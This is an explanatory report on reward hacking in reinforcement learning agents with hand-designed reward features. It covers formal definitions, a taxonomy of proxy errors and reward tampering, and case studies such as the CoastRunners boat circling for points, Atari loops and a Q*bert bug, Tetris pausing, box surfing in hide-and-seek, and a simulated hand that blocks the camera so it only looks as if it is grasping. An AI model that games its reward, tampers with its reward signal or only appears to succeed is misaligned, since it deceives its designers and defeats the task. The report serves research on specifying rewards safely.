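# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning agents with hand-designed features

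## Features, proxy rewards and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a formula turns what happened into a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. In many applications, a designer writes the formula by hand as a weighted sum of things a computer can measure, such as distance covered, points scored and collisions. Reward hacking occurs when an agent increases its reward through behaviour that does badly at the intended task.

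Examples of reward hacking are decades old, but the modern framing comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). They sorted accidents with machine learning systems by where the process went wrong, and "avoiding reward hacking" was one of their five research problems. They described it as the case where the written objective has a clever, easy solution that formally maximises it but perverts the designer's intent. They thought it more fruitful to look for general causes that make the right objective hard for anyone to write, such as goals that the agent can only partly observe, than to treat each bad reward as one designer's mistake.

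### Policies, returns and feature counts

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, in each state. An episode of following a policy produces a trajectory, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. Designers often multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Because the return depends partly on chance, the measure of a policy is its expected return.

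A feature is a number that the designer's rule computes from a state, an action or a whole trajectory. If φ is a vector of features and w is a vector of their weights, the reward is r = w·φ. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. The weights determine the exact trade-offs. Although Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, they did not believe they could specify the weights with confidence. They reported that in practice people tweak the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

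A short derivation, also theirs, explains much of what follows. The return of a policy π is the expected sum of γᵗ r over the steps t. Replace r by w·φ. The weights are the same at every step and for every policy, so they move outside the expectation:

return of π = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the feature counts, which are the expected (discounted) totals of each feature when the agent follows π. A policy's return is the dot product of the weights and its feature counts, so two policies with the same feature counts get the same return under every choice of weights. If one of them is good and the other terrible, the designer needs another feature to give them different returns.

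In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) write the return for a reward of any form as a sum over all state-action pairs, where each pair's reward is multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy visits it. These visit frequencies make up the policy's occupancy measure. Feature counts summarize the occupancy measure, usually with a large loss of detail. A grid with thousands of state-action pairs may be reduced to three or four counts, and a reward computed from those counts cannot depend on anything the summary leaves out.

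The proxy reward is the reward that the designer writes down and the agent is trained on. The true reward would score behaviour as the designer intends, but it is usually not available in training. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the two rewards separate weight vectors. It describes the designer's job as choosing proxy weights so that an agent trained on them, in the environment the designer has in mind, earns a high true reward. The true reward may not be a weighted sum of the designer's features, and Abbeel and Ng allow for this with an error term for whatever the features fail to express.

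### A vacuum robot with a bad reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite an example from Russell and Norvig's 2010 textbook, in which a vacuum cleaner ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect more. In a version invented for this report, the floor holds 10 units of dust and an episode lasts 50 steps, without discounting. In each step the robot can collect one unit, dump one unit or do nothing. The proxy reward is 1 per unit collected. The true reward at each step is minus the amount of dust on the floor after that step.

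| Policy | Units collected | Dust on floor, summed over steps | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect everything, then stop | 10 | 45 | 10 | −45 |
| Collect everything, then dump and re-collect one unit in alternate steps | 30 | 65 | 30 | −65 |
| Collect and dump one unit in alternate steps for 40 steps, then collect everything | 30 | 425 | 30 | −425 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 500 | 0 | −500 |

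The tidy robot leaves 9 units on the floor after the first step, 8 after the second and so on down to 0, for a total of 45. The remaining 40 steps are enough for 20 dumps and 20 re-collections. Each re-collection earns 1, and each dump leaves one unit on the floor for one step, so dumping and re-collecting raises the proxy return by 20 and lowers the true return by 20.

The two middle columns are the feature counts. The proxy weights on them are (1, 0) and the true weights are (0, −1). No policy can earn more than 30 from the proxy, because a dump must come before every unit beyond the first ten. A perfect learner therefore earns 30, while a less capable one might stop at 10 and do the job better. The policy in the third row is worse because it leaves the floor dirty for most of the episode, yet its proxy return is also 30. A log of the proxy return would not show which of the two policies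 the robot had learned.

### Features in the reward, features in the state

One list of hand-designed features defines the reward, and another often describes the state, which is the input the policy uses to pick an action. The two lists are easy to confuse, but omissions from them cause different problems. The agent is rewarded for the wrong thing when the reward list is incomplete, whereas gaps in the state list leave it unable to distinguish situations that call for different actions, so it has to act the same way in them. For example, a vacuum robot whose input doesn't include the dust's location will leave dust behind even with the true reward.

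In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) specifies both the features and the reward in full. A simulated robot works on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one a disposal bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. The reward counts the cells that do not register as dirty, including those covered by a rug. The robot's features are more detailed, with 126 binary numbers that encode its position, whether it is carrying dirt, and which of four conditions each cell is in, with "covered" separate from "empty". The robot can therefore tell hidden dirt from a clean floor, but it receives the same reward for both.

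Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that only covers dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor's final count of clean cells, with no genuine disposals. The policy that delivers dirt to the bin averaged 23.9, with 3.6 genuine disposals. Osei then trained a small neural network for 500 episodes on the sensor's reward plus a guidance term for approaching dirt or the bin. On one fixed layout, the network finished with a count of 23, having laid two rugs and delivered no dirt. The published figures are off by one somewhere, because the sensor counted 20 cells as clean at the start and two rugs should raise that to 22. The lack of deliveries is still expected, because laying a rug takes one action and a delivery requires walking across the grid.

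Better information about the world probably does not help an agent when the flaw is in its reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated environments. In one, an agent tightens or loosens social-distancing rules during an epidemic. It sees test results but not the true number of infections, which counts in its reward. When Pan and colleagues raised the testing rate to give the agent better information, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward, which also includes the political cost of restrictions, fell slightly.

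When the designer computes the reward from the agent's own sensors, the same features can serve as the agent's input and determine its reward. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office robot that earns reward for seeing no messes, which it can achieve by closing its eyes. They point out that some reward over actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but it often involves complicated long-term dependencies that make it prohibitively hard to use.

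The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from bugs in the observations by their symptoms. Under reward hacking, the training reward rises but the real task metrics do not improve with it, whereas a bug in the observations makes learning unstable or impossible. The book recommends logging the real task metrics separately from the training reward. The symptom is less clear when the observations are merely incomplete, because training can then settle smoothly on a mediocre policy.

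### How a feature reward can miss its aim

The simplest mistake is to leave out a feature. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects grass and dirt paths, so she builds detectors for those and uses them to define the reward. The robot then encounters lava, which the reward has no feature for. The detectors return arbitrary values, and the robot may drive straight into it.

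Pan and colleagues name three further ways a proxy can differ from the true reward, all illustrated with traffic. In misweighting, the proxy has the right features but the wrong relative weights. If the true reward combines commute time with acceleration, which stands for carbon emissions, a designer who sets the weight on acceleration too low gets cars that pollute too much. The vacuum robot has the same problem if the designer keeps the reward for collecting and adds a penalty of c for each unit on the floor at each step. Each time the robot dumps a unit and collects it again, it gains 1 and loses c. At c = 0.5 the robot still gains by dumping, at c = 1 the first two policies in the table tie at −35, and keeping the floor clean scores higher only when c is above 1.

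An ontological error uses a different measure for the same concept. Congestion, for example, can mean a high average commute time or a low average speed, which sound interchangeable. In Pan and colleagues' simulation of a highway merge, the learning agent controls a car on the on-ramp. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp. This raises the average speed because the many cars already on the highway keep their speed, but the stopped car never finishes its commute. Rewarding "dust collected" in place of "clean floor" is also an ontological error, as is rewarding a robot for using up cleaning supplies, an example from Amodei and colleagues. Bleach consumption tracks cleaning well enough under ordinary conditions, but a robot can also use up bleach by pouring it down the drain. Amodei and colleagues classify this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation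 from economics that a metric stops being a good metric once people use it as a target.

A proxy reward has an error of scope when it measures the right thing but covers too little. For example, a city might monitor speeds only on highways because monitoring every road is too expensive. The agent then pushes congestion onto local streets.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still uses these types to classify misspecified rewards, but the boundaries between them are not strict. Pan and colleagues have no separate type for omission, and they class the epidemic reward that ignores political cost as ontological, though "omission" seems the more natural label. An omitted feature is also formally a feature with weight zero, which makes it an extreme case of misweighting. With a long enough list of features, all four mistakes could be written as wrong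 weights. The distinction is still useful in practice because a designer can fix a wrong weight with more tuning, whereas fixing a missing or badly chosen feature requires noticing the problem and then building a new measurement.

Five of the nine flawed rewards led to a drop in true reward: one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the single error of scope. With only nine cases, all constructed by the researchers, these counts don't establish that wrong weights are the milder problem. Whether a reward counts as harmless also depends on the test. The researchers' summary lists as harmless a misweighted reward for the Atari game Riverraid that under-penalised jerky movement, but in a separate experiment the true reward fell when they trained the agent on it for longer.

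### What counts as reward hacking, and what does not

Researchers agree on the central examples of reward hacking but not on its definition. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes misspecification, a property of the reward, from hacking, an event in training. A reward is misspecified if it fails to preserve the true reward's order of preference. Hacking occurs when optimisation then shifts behaviour towards what scores well on the proxy and worse on the true reward. By these definitions, the vacuum's reward was misspecified as soon as the designer wrote it, and the hacking began when the vacuum first dumped dirt. Skalse and colleagues instead define a property of the two rewards together, calling them hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Another definition is based on how closely the proxy and true rewards correlate under a policy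 already judged acceptable.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes a much more local definition, in which reward hacking occurs when the proxy greatly exceeds the true reward for at least one state-action pair. This does not seem right for the vacuum. The largest gap in the episode is 10, on the tidy robot's first step, when it collects a unit (proxy 1) and nine remain on the floor (true reward −9). A re-collection has a gap of only 1. The definition therefore fits ordinary cleaning of a dirty floor better than it fits the exploit, because it compares the two rewards at a single moment and leaves out what the agent could have done instead.

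Reward tampering is a narrower notion. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines it as inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. The agent can tamper with the reward function, for instance by changing the program that computes it or the feedback that trains it, or with the function's input, which is the information it has about the state of the world. The paper's running example uses a feature reward, the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks, so the weights are 1 and −1. An agent could tamper with the function by rewriting the program to give rocks a weight of 1, or with the input by making rocks look like diamonds to the sensor. The vacuum robot that dumps dust does neither, since it actually collects 30 units and the program counts them correctly.

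Everitt and colleagues exclude the "gaming" of a reward function from tampering. Amodei and colleagues instead count wireheading, in which an agent interferes with the machinery that computes its reward, as a particularly difficult form of reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues also treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and they call the line between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise". They argue that if the state records the effects of tampering, a reward function could penalise them like anything else, so a tampering agent is just exploiting another omission in the reward function. Osei's rug is a borderline case. The robot changes what the sensor reads, which sounds like tampering with the input. But the designer's formula explicitly lists "covered" as an acceptable condition of the cell, and deleting that word would remove the exploit.

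Negative side effects are also closely related to reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that moves a box across a room but knocks over a vase of water on the way, because its reward concerns only the box. An agent that causes a side effect is rewarded for doing what the designer wanted and damages something the reward leaves out, whereas a reward-hacking agent is rewarded for something the designer did not want. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, lists the two as separate problems, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues class the lava as a side effect and the dust-ejecting vacuum as reward hacking. Definitions that compare only returns cannot capture this difference, because in both cases the proxy return is high and the true return is poor. Pan and colleagues study the epidemic agent that ignores political cost as reward hacking, though by Amodei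 and colleagues' 2016 distinction it looks more like a side effect.

Performance on the proxy reward helps distinguish reward hacking from failure to learn, since an agent that has learned nothing does badly on the proxy too, like a vacuum robot that never moves. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the tested algorithms optimised the visible reward quite well after some tuning but still failed the specification problems. The paper attributes this to their lack of a mechanism for handling such problems. Amodei and colleagues use a separate category for agents that have a correct objective but misbehave because their training data is insufficient or poorly chosen, or because their model is too limited to learn what it should.

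Terminology also varies. Many authors use "specification gaming" as a synonym for reward hacking, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what models learn during training and "specification gaming" for what they do once deployed. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents that game a training signal from agents that break the intended constraints of their environment, though they say these categories overlap somewhat.

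None of these definitions specifies how badly an agent must do before its behaviour counts as poor. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy and a true reward are hackable does not tell anyone whether the trained policy is beneficial or harmful. The vacuum robot that collects everything and then plays with one unit of dust scores −65, compared with −45 for the tidy robot and −500 for no robot at all. A designer could reasonably call that behaviour a hack and still keep the robot running until the reward is fixed.

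## What agents have exploited in games and robots

In each case below, unlike the textbook example of the dust-dumping vacuum, someone actually ran a program to maximise a reward and got behaviour they had not wanted or expected. Most of the cases come from video games, where the existing score can serve as the reward, and from simulated robots, which can fail thousands of times without breaking anything.

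### Scoring in circles

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short post about an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

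An agent playing a boat-racing game found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course. The failure was obvious to anyone watching the boat, but a benchmark that recorded only scores would have rated the agent an excellent racer.

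OpenAI did not report a fix. It suggested having the agent imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, or having people rate the agent's episodes, and guessed that a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough. It also suggested having the agent infer from many similar games that the goal of a race is to finish. This could fail if an agent learned from racing games that leaving the road has minor consequences and assumed the same where the consequences are serious.

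DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate progress, which changed the best policy from racing to circling. This fairly describes their effect, but OpenAI says the targets were part of the game's own scoring. The scoring probably worked well enough for people, who already knew they were in a race.

An agent can earn more reward by repeating a loop than by finishing its task. Suppose that finishing earns F in total and ends the episode, while a loop earns c per lap and takes T steps. Over H steps the loop earns about cH/T, which is more than F once H exceeds FT/c. In an invented example where finishing earns 40 and a 10-step lap earns 4, the loop matches finishing after 100 steps and keeps earning after that. Discounting limits the value of the loop but doesn't necessarily make finishing better. With γ = 0.99 and the reward given at the end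 of each lap, endless circling is worth 4γ¹⁰/(1 − γ¹⁰), or about 38. Finishing at step 50 for all 40 points is worth only about 24, because the reward is discounted by γ⁵⁰.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) describe similar loops in five Atari games. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent took the same bonus over and over until the game timed out. They saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

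Unlike the boat, which outscored every normal race, the Bank Heist agent failed to reach a good score. It found a small, steady source of points early in training and kept repeating it. Better play would have earned more points, so this looks at least partly like a failure to learn, and better exploration might fix it without changing the game's scoring. In CoastRunners, better exploration would only have helped the agent find the lagoon sooner.

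The Atari agents trained on clipped rewards rather than the game's actual score. Clipping limits every reward to between −1 and 1, a common practice in Atari research, and in effect changes how much each scoring event counts. In Bowling, as Toromanoff and colleagues describe it, a run of ten strikes leads to one reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1. The agent learned to avoid strikes and spares and to knock the pins down one at a time. Clipping may also have contributed to the behaviour in Kangaroo, where the agent collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next, since a larger reward for changing level would have been clipped to the same size as the others. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend replacing clipping with methods that can handle rewards of very different sizes.

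Doing nothing can also be the easiest way to protect a score. In Tennis and Pitfall, agents play randomly at first and lose far more points than they win, so they learn to avoid playing, for example by never serving in Tennis. Toromanoff and colleagues end an episode after five minutes without any reward, mainly because emulator bugs can leave a game stuck forever. This rule keeps an agent that refuses to serve from holding up training, but the agent still scores higher by refusing than by playing and losing. The rule also doesn't prevent loops, because an agent that collects a bonus every few seconds never goes five minutes without a reward.

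### Q*bert and the unclipped score

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while enemies chase them. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on this and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s. In each round, their program made 798 copies of a neural network, added random noise to each copy's 1.7 million parameters and played one episode with each. It then combined the 50 best copies into the next network. The only feedback was the unclipped game score.

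One agent gathered some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed it over the edge. The agent lost a life by jumping, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so the agent could repeat the cycle.

Another agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game did not advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms started to blink, and the score rose to nearly 1 million within the episode's time limit.

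The researchers found both behaviours by watching the agents play, but the scores also contained a clue. The best of the three training runs averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, while the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. A standard deviation that much larger than the average probably means that a few scores were enormous. The agent that found the bug could not trigger it reliably, and 22 of its 30 evaluation runs ended with low scores. After one hour of training, no run averaged more than 8,000 points, so someone who checked the agents only at that point in the five-hour runs would have missed the exploit.

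Chrabaszcz and colleagues presented the exploits as evidence of what their method could discover, and changed nothing to prevent them. This is reasonable if the aim is a high score. But an average score of 263,242 is badly misleading to a researcher who uses Atari scores to measure general skill at playing games.

The unclipped score influenced behaviour in other games too. In Space Invaders, the best agent hit the mother-ship that occasionally crosses the top of the screen with 100 percent accuracy. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to where enemies appear so it could kill them as they arrived, although it could not tell when the invincibility ran out. The researchers say that without clipping the agent pays more attention to large rewards, sometimes at the cost of the main objective. Clipping pushes agents towards many small rewards instead, so neither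 choice guarantees that an agent will play the game well by a person's standards.

### The program that paused Tetris

Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, tried to avoid writing a separate objective for each game. The paper appeared at a humorous conference, but the program was real. Murphy briefly recorded himself playing a Nintendo game, and the program searched the console's 2,048 bytes of memory for values that tended to go up during the recording, which might include the score, the level number or Mario's position on the screen.

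The program arranged these bytes into ordered lists. It compared two moments of play by the first byte in a list and used later bytes only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words. It built many such lists, each with a weight, and used an emulator to search possible futures for button presses that would make them go up. The program used search rather than reinforcement learning, and it inferred its objective from a recording. But the objective was still a weighted set of measured features, and it had some of the same weaknesses as a reward written by hand.

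In the Nintendo version of Tetris, placing a piece earns a few points. The program placed pieces as soon as possible without packing them together, and it never completed a line. Murphy judged the result worse than random. The program paused the game just before the next piece would have ended it, and left it paused.

It also paused Bubble Bobble, a game in which small dinosaurs trap monsters in bubbles, but there the tactic was useful. When the situation looked bad, the program paused for about a thousand frames while it tried different possible futures. Once it found a good one, it resumed play and quickly killed three monsters. The program got further in the game than Murphy had in his recording. Murphy suspected that it counted a paused game as modest progress, because some bytes, such as the one that tracks the position in the music, keep advancing during a pause.

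The obvious fix is to remove the start button, which the program had learned to use only because Murphy pressed it to get through the menus. He was reluctant to ban it and suggested letting the program skip a turn, so it could wait for a better future without pausing. That might make pausing unnecessary in Bubble Bobble, but it would probably not help in Tetris, where every future ends in a loss and resuming gains nothing.

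The Karate Kid shows the effect of a missing feature. A player wins a fight by reducing the opponent's health, but Murphy's program could only track bytes that went up. The fighter used all his most powerful kicks on weak early opponents, sometimes faced the wrong way, and lost in the final round of the tournament. Murphy proposed letting each byte count in either direction, but he worried that the program could then find a pattern in almost any short recording.

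Murphy also meant to weight each list by how much its value rose from the start to the end of the recording, but a bug made the program treat the starting value as zero. A list that began high therefore received credit for a rise that never happened. He discovered the bug only while writing the paper, after spending much time tuning the search. Fixing it produced what he called "a huge breakthrough in the quality of the output".

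An agent can exploit a bug without hacking its reward. Super Mario Bros. has a bug that counts touching an enemy as a stomp whenever Mario is moving downward, even if the enemy is above him. Murphy's program used this to bounce off an enemy and reach a platform that Mario would otherwise have missed. The bounce helped Mario get through the level, which was what Murphy wanted.

### Hide-and-seek and the edge of the world

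In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders received 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Each episode lasted 240 steps. During the first 40 percent, the seekers could not move and neither team received a reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

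This reward does not require the hiders to stay near the seekers. Packt Hub, a technology news site, repeated OpenAI's description that without a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran away with it endlessly. Baker and colleagues also mention hiders that ran out of the environment while using boxes as shields. The fix was an extra feature in the reward, a penalty of −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

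The penalty seems large enough, provided that it applies at every step. A hider gains at most 2 per step by being hidden instead of seen, so a penalty of 10 per step outweighs the gain from running away. If the penalty applied only once, the hider could offset it with five steps out of sight, and the seekers hunt for 144 steps. A designer who adds such a penalty therefore has to decide how often it applies as well as how large it is.

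Even with the penalty in place, the teams found strategies the researchers had not expected. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers later used ramps to climb in, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage, but after 380 million episodes the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter. The simulation let an agent apply force to itself even when it was not on the ground, so an agent holding the box beneath it could move the box along. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes first.

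Unlike running away, box surfing served the reward's intended purpose, because it helped the seekers find the hiders. But it relied on physics the researchers had not expected. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that the researchers had not known their environment supported some of the strategies. They left surfing in and counted it as one of six stages of learning. This does no harm in a game, but a company that trained a real robot in the same simulator would get a useless policy, because a real box would not move.

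The total reward was also a poor guide to what the agents were doing. When one team improves, the other team's reward falls, so agents may be learning a great deal while their reward stays flat or falls. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Baker and colleagues tracked the agents' progress by measuring how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. They warned that choosing adequate measurements would become difficult and costly in larger environments.

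### Robots

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. A reward for the finished stack alone did not work, because random movements almost never produce one. The researchers therefore added rewards for the earlier parts of the task:

| Part of the task | What the program measured | Reward |
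|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point where the fingertips would meet is close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1 |
| Approach the brick | Distance from the fingers to the first brick | 0 to 0.125, rising as the distance falls |
| Carry the brick | Distance from the held brick to its place on the second brick | 0.25 to 0.5, rising as the distance falls |

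The researchers ran into three unexpected failures while designing this reward. In one, the arm flipped the brick over because the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, which later accounts identify as the underside. Turning the brick upside down raised its underside, so the arm could increase the measured height without lifting the brick. The researchers had reasoned that a brick can only be well above the table if the arm is holding it, which is sensible for the brick as a whole, but the program measured only one point.

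In another failure, the arm picked up the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. The reward for grasping was the same whether or not the grip allowed stacking, so the arm could not learn which grips were useful until it had some experience of stacking.

The remaining failure was an arm that held on to the brick and did not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. The weights in the table suggest that the reward itself was not the cause. With 100 steps left, holding the brick in the air earns 25, while spending 10 unrewarded steps to stack it earns 90 over the remaining 90 steps. The weights may have been different when the failure occurred, but with similar values a perfect learner would stack the bricks. A real learner loses the grasping reward first and may never get far enough to discover the larger reward for stacking.

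Popov and colleagues eventually got the arm to stack the bricks, but when the bricks started on the table, it succeeded only with the full set of rewards. When they instead started episodes at points along the path of an arm that could already do the task, the reward for a finished stack was enough by itself, and the arm learned within 1 million steps. The best policies stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 attempts from random starting positions. Changing where episodes start removed the need for the features that had caused the trouble, but it requires a demonstrator or a trained policy.

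In an older case, described in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew (2004) used a standard learning algorithm to train a small autonomous Lego robot on two tasks, with differing results. The robot became a well-known example because, when it was supposed to follow a line, it shuttled back and forth instead. If the reward is for staying on the line, shuttling is a safe way to earn it, since the robot never has to risk a bend. This is a much simpler form of the CoastRunners loop. The bicycle and soccer agents, discussed later with intermediate rewards, failed similarly by collecting rewards for progress without making any.

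Some cases are harder to classify. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues described a simulated Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, that moved by cartwheeling. The usual reward for this task is forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, and cartwheeling may be a good way to earn it. The cartwheel is a success if the researcher only wanted to test whether an algorithm can maximise a number, but a failure if the policy is meant to show how a legged robot could run. In the second case, the reward needs a feature for posture or for which parts of the body touch the ground.

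Agents can also exploit learned rewards. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on a reward from a neural network fitted to people's judgements of short video clips. A simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A hand-written feature for contact between the fingers and the object would have exposed this, but the designer could have chosen the wrong reference point for that feature.

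### Tomatoes in a test environment

*AI Safety Gridworlds*, the set of small test environments from the previous section, contains reward hacks that the researchers put there on purpose. In one environment, an agent on a 5-by-7 grid waters tomatoes, and its reward depends on how many tomatoes it sees as watered. When the agent stands on one particular cell, every tomato looks watered, so the reward is high even as the real plants dry out. A second score, which the agent never receives, counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

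Another environment is a 3-by-3 version of the boat race. The designer wants the agent to travel around the track but rewards it for crossing marked cells in the right direction. The agent can earn this reward by stepping back and forth over a single marked cell.

These environments are useful because the researcher has the true reward, which nobody had for CoastRunners. The researcher can measure how much true reward the agent loses through a hack, check whether a proposed remedy reduces that loss, and repeat the test with another algorithm. But someone put the bucket in the tomato world to see whether the agent would use it, and any competent learner would probably come across it on such a small grid, so the tomato world is not evidence that agents find hacks nobody anticipated.

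### Krakovna's list and the limits of case reports

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has kept a public list of cases like these since 2018 and invites readers to send in more. Many people who have heard of the CoastRunners boat or the Lego arm probably know them from this list or from something based on it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) is a similar collection of 26 anecdotes.

Such a list is strong evidence that exploits occur, and the well-documented boat case alone shows that an agent can score highly without doing the task. The list is also a good guide to the forms that exploits take. In several of the cases above, the agent could collect a reward repeatedly, and in others it protected its score by not playing. A designer can check a new reward for both problems before training.

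The list doesn't show how often agents exploit their rewards. People submit cases that are surprising or funny, and OpenAI called the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing". Nobody submits the hundreds of agents that learned to walk, stack or race as intended. The bias also runs the other way, because many exploits probably never reach a list. Some go unnoticed, and an engineer who sees a robot shuttling along a line is likely to change the reward and write nothing about it. Even published accounts can be brief. Popov and colleagues gave their three failures a single sentence, and the abstract of Vamplew's paper mentions only "differing results".

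A few of the original papers give some idea of how many attempts lay behind the cases. Murphy documented every game he had tried, and his program used the pause button to avoid trouble in two of seven. Toromanoff and colleagues reported loops in five of 61 games, but they trained most of the agents only once and did not describe a systematic search for loops. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found their two most striking exploits in one game out of eight. Baker and colleagues' runaway hiders were rare. These figures can't be combined into a single rate because the algorithms, the rewards and the care with which people looked for exploits all differed. The loops in Bank Heist and the other four games may not belong in the count, for the reasons given above.

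Some details of these cases changed as they were retold. OpenAI's post described the CoastRunners targets as part of the game's own scoring, but by 2020 they were being described as a shaping reward. Popov and colleagues referred to a wrong reference point, which later accounts identify as the underside of the brick. The later versions are clearer and may well be correct, but they make the designer's mistake look more obvious than it probably was at the time.

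To estimate how often reward hacking happens, researchers would have to collect rewards that designers had written in good faith, train agents on all of them, inspect the behaviour in every run and publish all the results, including those from runs without hacking. Pan and colleagues made their rewards flawed on purpose, so their results show how often agents exploit a known flaw, not how often designers leave one in.

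## Choosing features: what happens to what the reward leaves out

A reward built from features leaves out whatever its designer did not think of or could not measure. Russell warned in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which may be very bad if people care about one of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modeled this problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) and worked out when an omission does serious harm.

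### A world with limited resources

The model describes the state of the world with L numbers, called attributes, each of which measures something a person values. The person's utility increases whenever any attribute increases. All attributes draw on the same limited resources, so once those are all in use, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

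The designer gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the L attributes and increases with each of those. The robot can change the world along any path that the resources allow, as long as the proxy eventually approaches its highest possible value. The designer knows nothing else about how the robot works, so the results don't depend on a particular learning algorithm.

This set-up isolates the effect of leaving something out, because everything in the proxy is worth having and the robot measures it perfectly. The model therefore doesn't cover the CoastRunners boat, whose points were worth little in themselves, or the Lego arm, whose program measured the wrong point on the brick. The model also assigns a value to the state of the world at each moment, whereas reinforcement learning adds up rewards over an episode.

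### Why omitted attributes fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 shows that if a robot optimising a proxy eventually settles in one state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy's value, so the robot could not have finished optimising. This holds for any weights in the proxy, so a designer can't protect an omitted attribute by tuning the weights on the included ones.

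Reaching the floor may do little harm, because the floor may be high or the gains elsewhere may be worth more. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the harm has no limit. For every level of utility, however low, the set of states that the resources allow and that give at least that much utility must be compact, which here means that every attribute stays within finite bounds across the set. Loosely, any large enough change to the world is either impossible or takes utility below that level. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to any given level or below, as long as some omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

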